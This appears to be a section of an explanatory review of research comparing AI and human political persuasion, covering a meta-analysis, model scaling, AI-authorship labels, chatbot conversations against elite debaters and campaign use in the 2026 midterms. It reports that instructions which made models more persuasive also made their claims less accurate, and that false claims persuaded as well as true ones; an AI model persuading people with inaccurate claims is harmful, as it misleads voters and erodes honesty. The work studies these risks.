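The human benchmarks also differed, with real campaign propaganda in one case and messages by ordinary supporters of a policy in the Stanford experiments. Neither is a very high standard. Only 38.7% of readers found the original propaganda trustworthy, and it contained typos and grammatical errors.

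Human selection helped in this experiment as well. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles did not make the intended point. After a person removed them, agreement rose to 45.6%, which was no longer significantly below the figure for the originals. Spotting an article that misses its point is easier than the task in the Stanford study, where people had to guess which of five messages would persuade others. Goldstein and colleagues also report 52.7% agreement for the best GPT-3 article on each topic, written from improved instructions. However, they picked the best articles using the same survey results, which favours articles that did well by chance.

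### The average across studies

In December 2025, Hölbling and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies. It covers 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven papers, with 17,422 participants, and includes Stanford's Studies 1 and 2 and the propaganda experiment. Because the studies used different scales, the researchers converted each result into Hedges' *g*:

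*g* = (AI average − human average) ÷ standard deviation × a small-sample correction

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If it were 25 points on a 0–100 scale, a *g* of 0.02 would mean AI was half a point more persuasive.

The average was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.048 to 0.093. Assuming the same standard deviation of 25, that interval would run from 1.2 points in favour of the humans to 2.3 points in favour of AI. The rough parity in the Stanford experiments was therefore typical of the research up to May 2025, when Hölbling and colleagues ended their search.

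The average combines studies with very different results. The researchers estimated that about 76% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies and the rest was due to chance. Some experiments measured policy support, one measured quiz answers, and the two from Karinshak and colleagues measured only how effective readers thought a message was.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by model, topic and format. No factor was significant on its own. When they tested all three together, AI did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. That analysis fitted six coefficients to only 12 results, so it could easily have picked up chance patterns. It also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models when the other factors were held equal, which is another reason for caution.

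### Larger models and professional writers

Bai and colleagues predicted that their results would hold for newer models. The best test of this for single messages is *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford, led several of the later experiments. In this one, 25,982 Americans gave their views on one of ten policy issues, most of them after reading a message of 150 to 250 words by one of 24 models or by human researchers.

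A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.77 points. Larger models were more persuasive, but with diminishing returns. Persuasion rose by 1.26 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of a model's parameter count (parameters are the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Doubling a model's size therefore added about 0.9 points (1.26 × ln 2), whether from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters or from 100 billion to 200 billion.

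Another curve fitted the data somewhat better and levelled off even sooner. The researchers assumed that the largest model in the experiment had 300 billion parameters, and this curve implied that a model ten times that size would gain less than one point. A model with only 7 billion parameters was already about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the leading models tested. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by humans.

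Small models sometimes wrote incoherent messages, strayed from the topic or argued for the wrong side, and larger models rarely did. The researchers suggest that once a model can reliably complete the task, making it larger brings little improvement. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it fits the propaganda experiment, where discarding a few failed articles closed the gap.

The Stanford study did not test messages by professional writers. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested messages from political consultants against GPT-4's on 4,955 Americans. GPT-4's messages were more persuasive by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and 2.4 points when arguing against one. The advantage came mainly from right-leaning messages, such as arguments against vaccine mandates. On left-leaning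 messages, GPT-4 and the consultants were about equal. The result shows that a model can write as persuasively as some professionals, but because the advantage was uneven, it is doubtful that it holds generally.

### Telling readers that AI wrote the message

Most readers in the Stanford experiments assumed that a person had written the AI messages, so the messages may have worked only because of that mistake. Gallegos and colleagues tested this by giving all their participants AI-written text. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

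Labelling the message as AI-written changed its effect by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from -1.73 to 1.96. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it. Older readers, however, responded less to the message when it was labelled as AI-written than when it was labelled as human-written.

The experiment is a limited test of labelling laws. The label described the AI as an expert, which may have made it more credible. The messages covered little-debated issues, and the researchers had corrected their factual errors. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that most of the effect in the Stanford study came from readers not knowing that an AI wrote the messages.

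Readers' assumptions about authorship had also changed by 2024. When the message had no label, 39% of participants thought a person had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. In Stanford's Study 2, nearly all participants had assumed the author was human.

### From messages to conversations

A chatbot, unlike a fixed text, can answer objections and keep adding arguments. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models in three experiments with 76,977 participants. In the preprint version, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) more than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points (52%). These figures imply that the messages moved people by about seven points and the conversations by about ten.

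Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Another method resembled the Stanford team's human-in-the-loop condition, with software in place of the human judge. At each turn the model produced at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would persuade best. The method raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, about the same as that of a much larger commercial model.

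The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The Stanford team hadn't checked the accuracy of its messages, so nobody knows whether the same trade-off affected them.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor personalised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one, though some other studies have found an advantage for conversation.

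### Chatbots against campaign videos

Campaigns mostly reach voters through advertisements, so *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people on video in two experiments with 10,417 participants. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as persuasive on immigration as a three-minute video of a teacher, both immediately and five weeks later. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds across three issues, and the ads did slightly better on one of the two measures.

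The result changed with newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four chatbots in August 2025. Conversations with them raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video.

Chen, Kalla and Le also report an AI advantage on the minimum wage, but the evidence is weaker. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so they used the human result from the 2025 study and adjusted it for differences between the samples. A second experiment with even newer models had no human comparison.

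Better models may explain only part of the change. The chatbots in the 2026 study also wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, more than twice as many as in the 2025 experiments, and had different instructions.

### Chatbots against skilled persuaders

The strongest evidence that AI can out-persuade people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which Hackenburg and colleagues released in June 2026. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated a British policy proposal, chatted by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

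The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to world champions in debating:

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI's average.

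AI was also better at winning over opponents. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The Stanford team had found that written messages had larger effects on people who already leaned towards a policy, but that pattern may not apply to conversations.

#### Speed and length

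The researchers then tried to close the gap by inviting 43 of the debaters back for about eight hours of coaching. The debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their gain of one point was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The other approach was to hold the AI to roughly human speed and length. Debaters had typically taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval from -1.7 to 1.6).

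The restriction also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims had larger effects, and this explained most of the AI's lead. Confident language did not explain the lead, although the earlier quiz experiment had suggested it might. The AI used fewer words such as "completely" than the human persuaders did.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship with whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

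The explanation based on claims is plausible but not settled. The researchers changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and they didn't randomly assign the number of claims. Chen, Kalla and Le found that instructions to use information made GPT-4.1 less persuasive but made the other three models slightly more persuasive. The chat rules may also have held the humans back by preventing them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply.

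#### What this suggests about the parity in 2022

The Stanford design removed most of the advantages AI has in conversation. Each reader saw one text, and the AI and human texts were similar in length. Readers couldn't tell that the model had written its text in seconds while the person had taken much longer. In the 2026 experiments, an unrestricted AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation (294 words per turn over about 6.5 turns), eight times the length of an average Stanford message.

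Format is probably only part of the explanation. The restricted AI matched coached elite debaters, who moved opinions by 9.7 points, about twice as much as random laypeople did. A current model held to human length would therefore probably beat an ordinary person in conversation, whereas GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 only matched lay writers. Newer models may argue better, but the Stanford writers also had time to compose a text for a policy they supported, while the laypeople in 2026 had to respond live to a stranger. An experiment comparing old models, new models and lay writers, all at one fixed length, would help separate these explanations.

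For the same reasons, scores from the two formats are not directly comparable. AI conversations in the 2026 study moved opinions by about 13 points, while GPT-3's messages in Stanford's Study 1 moved them by 3.62. This doesn't mean that AI became three or four times as persuasive, because the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and covered different policies in a different country.

### Political action and the 2026 midterms

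The Stanford results on policy support are a poor guide to what AI messages would make people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. However, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

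All these experiments paid people to take part, whereas a campaign must first get a voter's attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated in 2025 that chatbots could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, but that traditional campaigning was much easier to scale up. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that campaigns experimented with AI text messaging during the 2026 midterms, sometimes to persuade voters.

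Spending figures only partly test Willer's concern that divisive AI content would flood social media before those elections. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that this sum was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 cycle. It covers paid advertising, not posts from fake accounts, and doesn't measure how divisive the ads were or whether they changed anyone's mind. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads and their party lost heavily, but it might have done better or worse without the ads.
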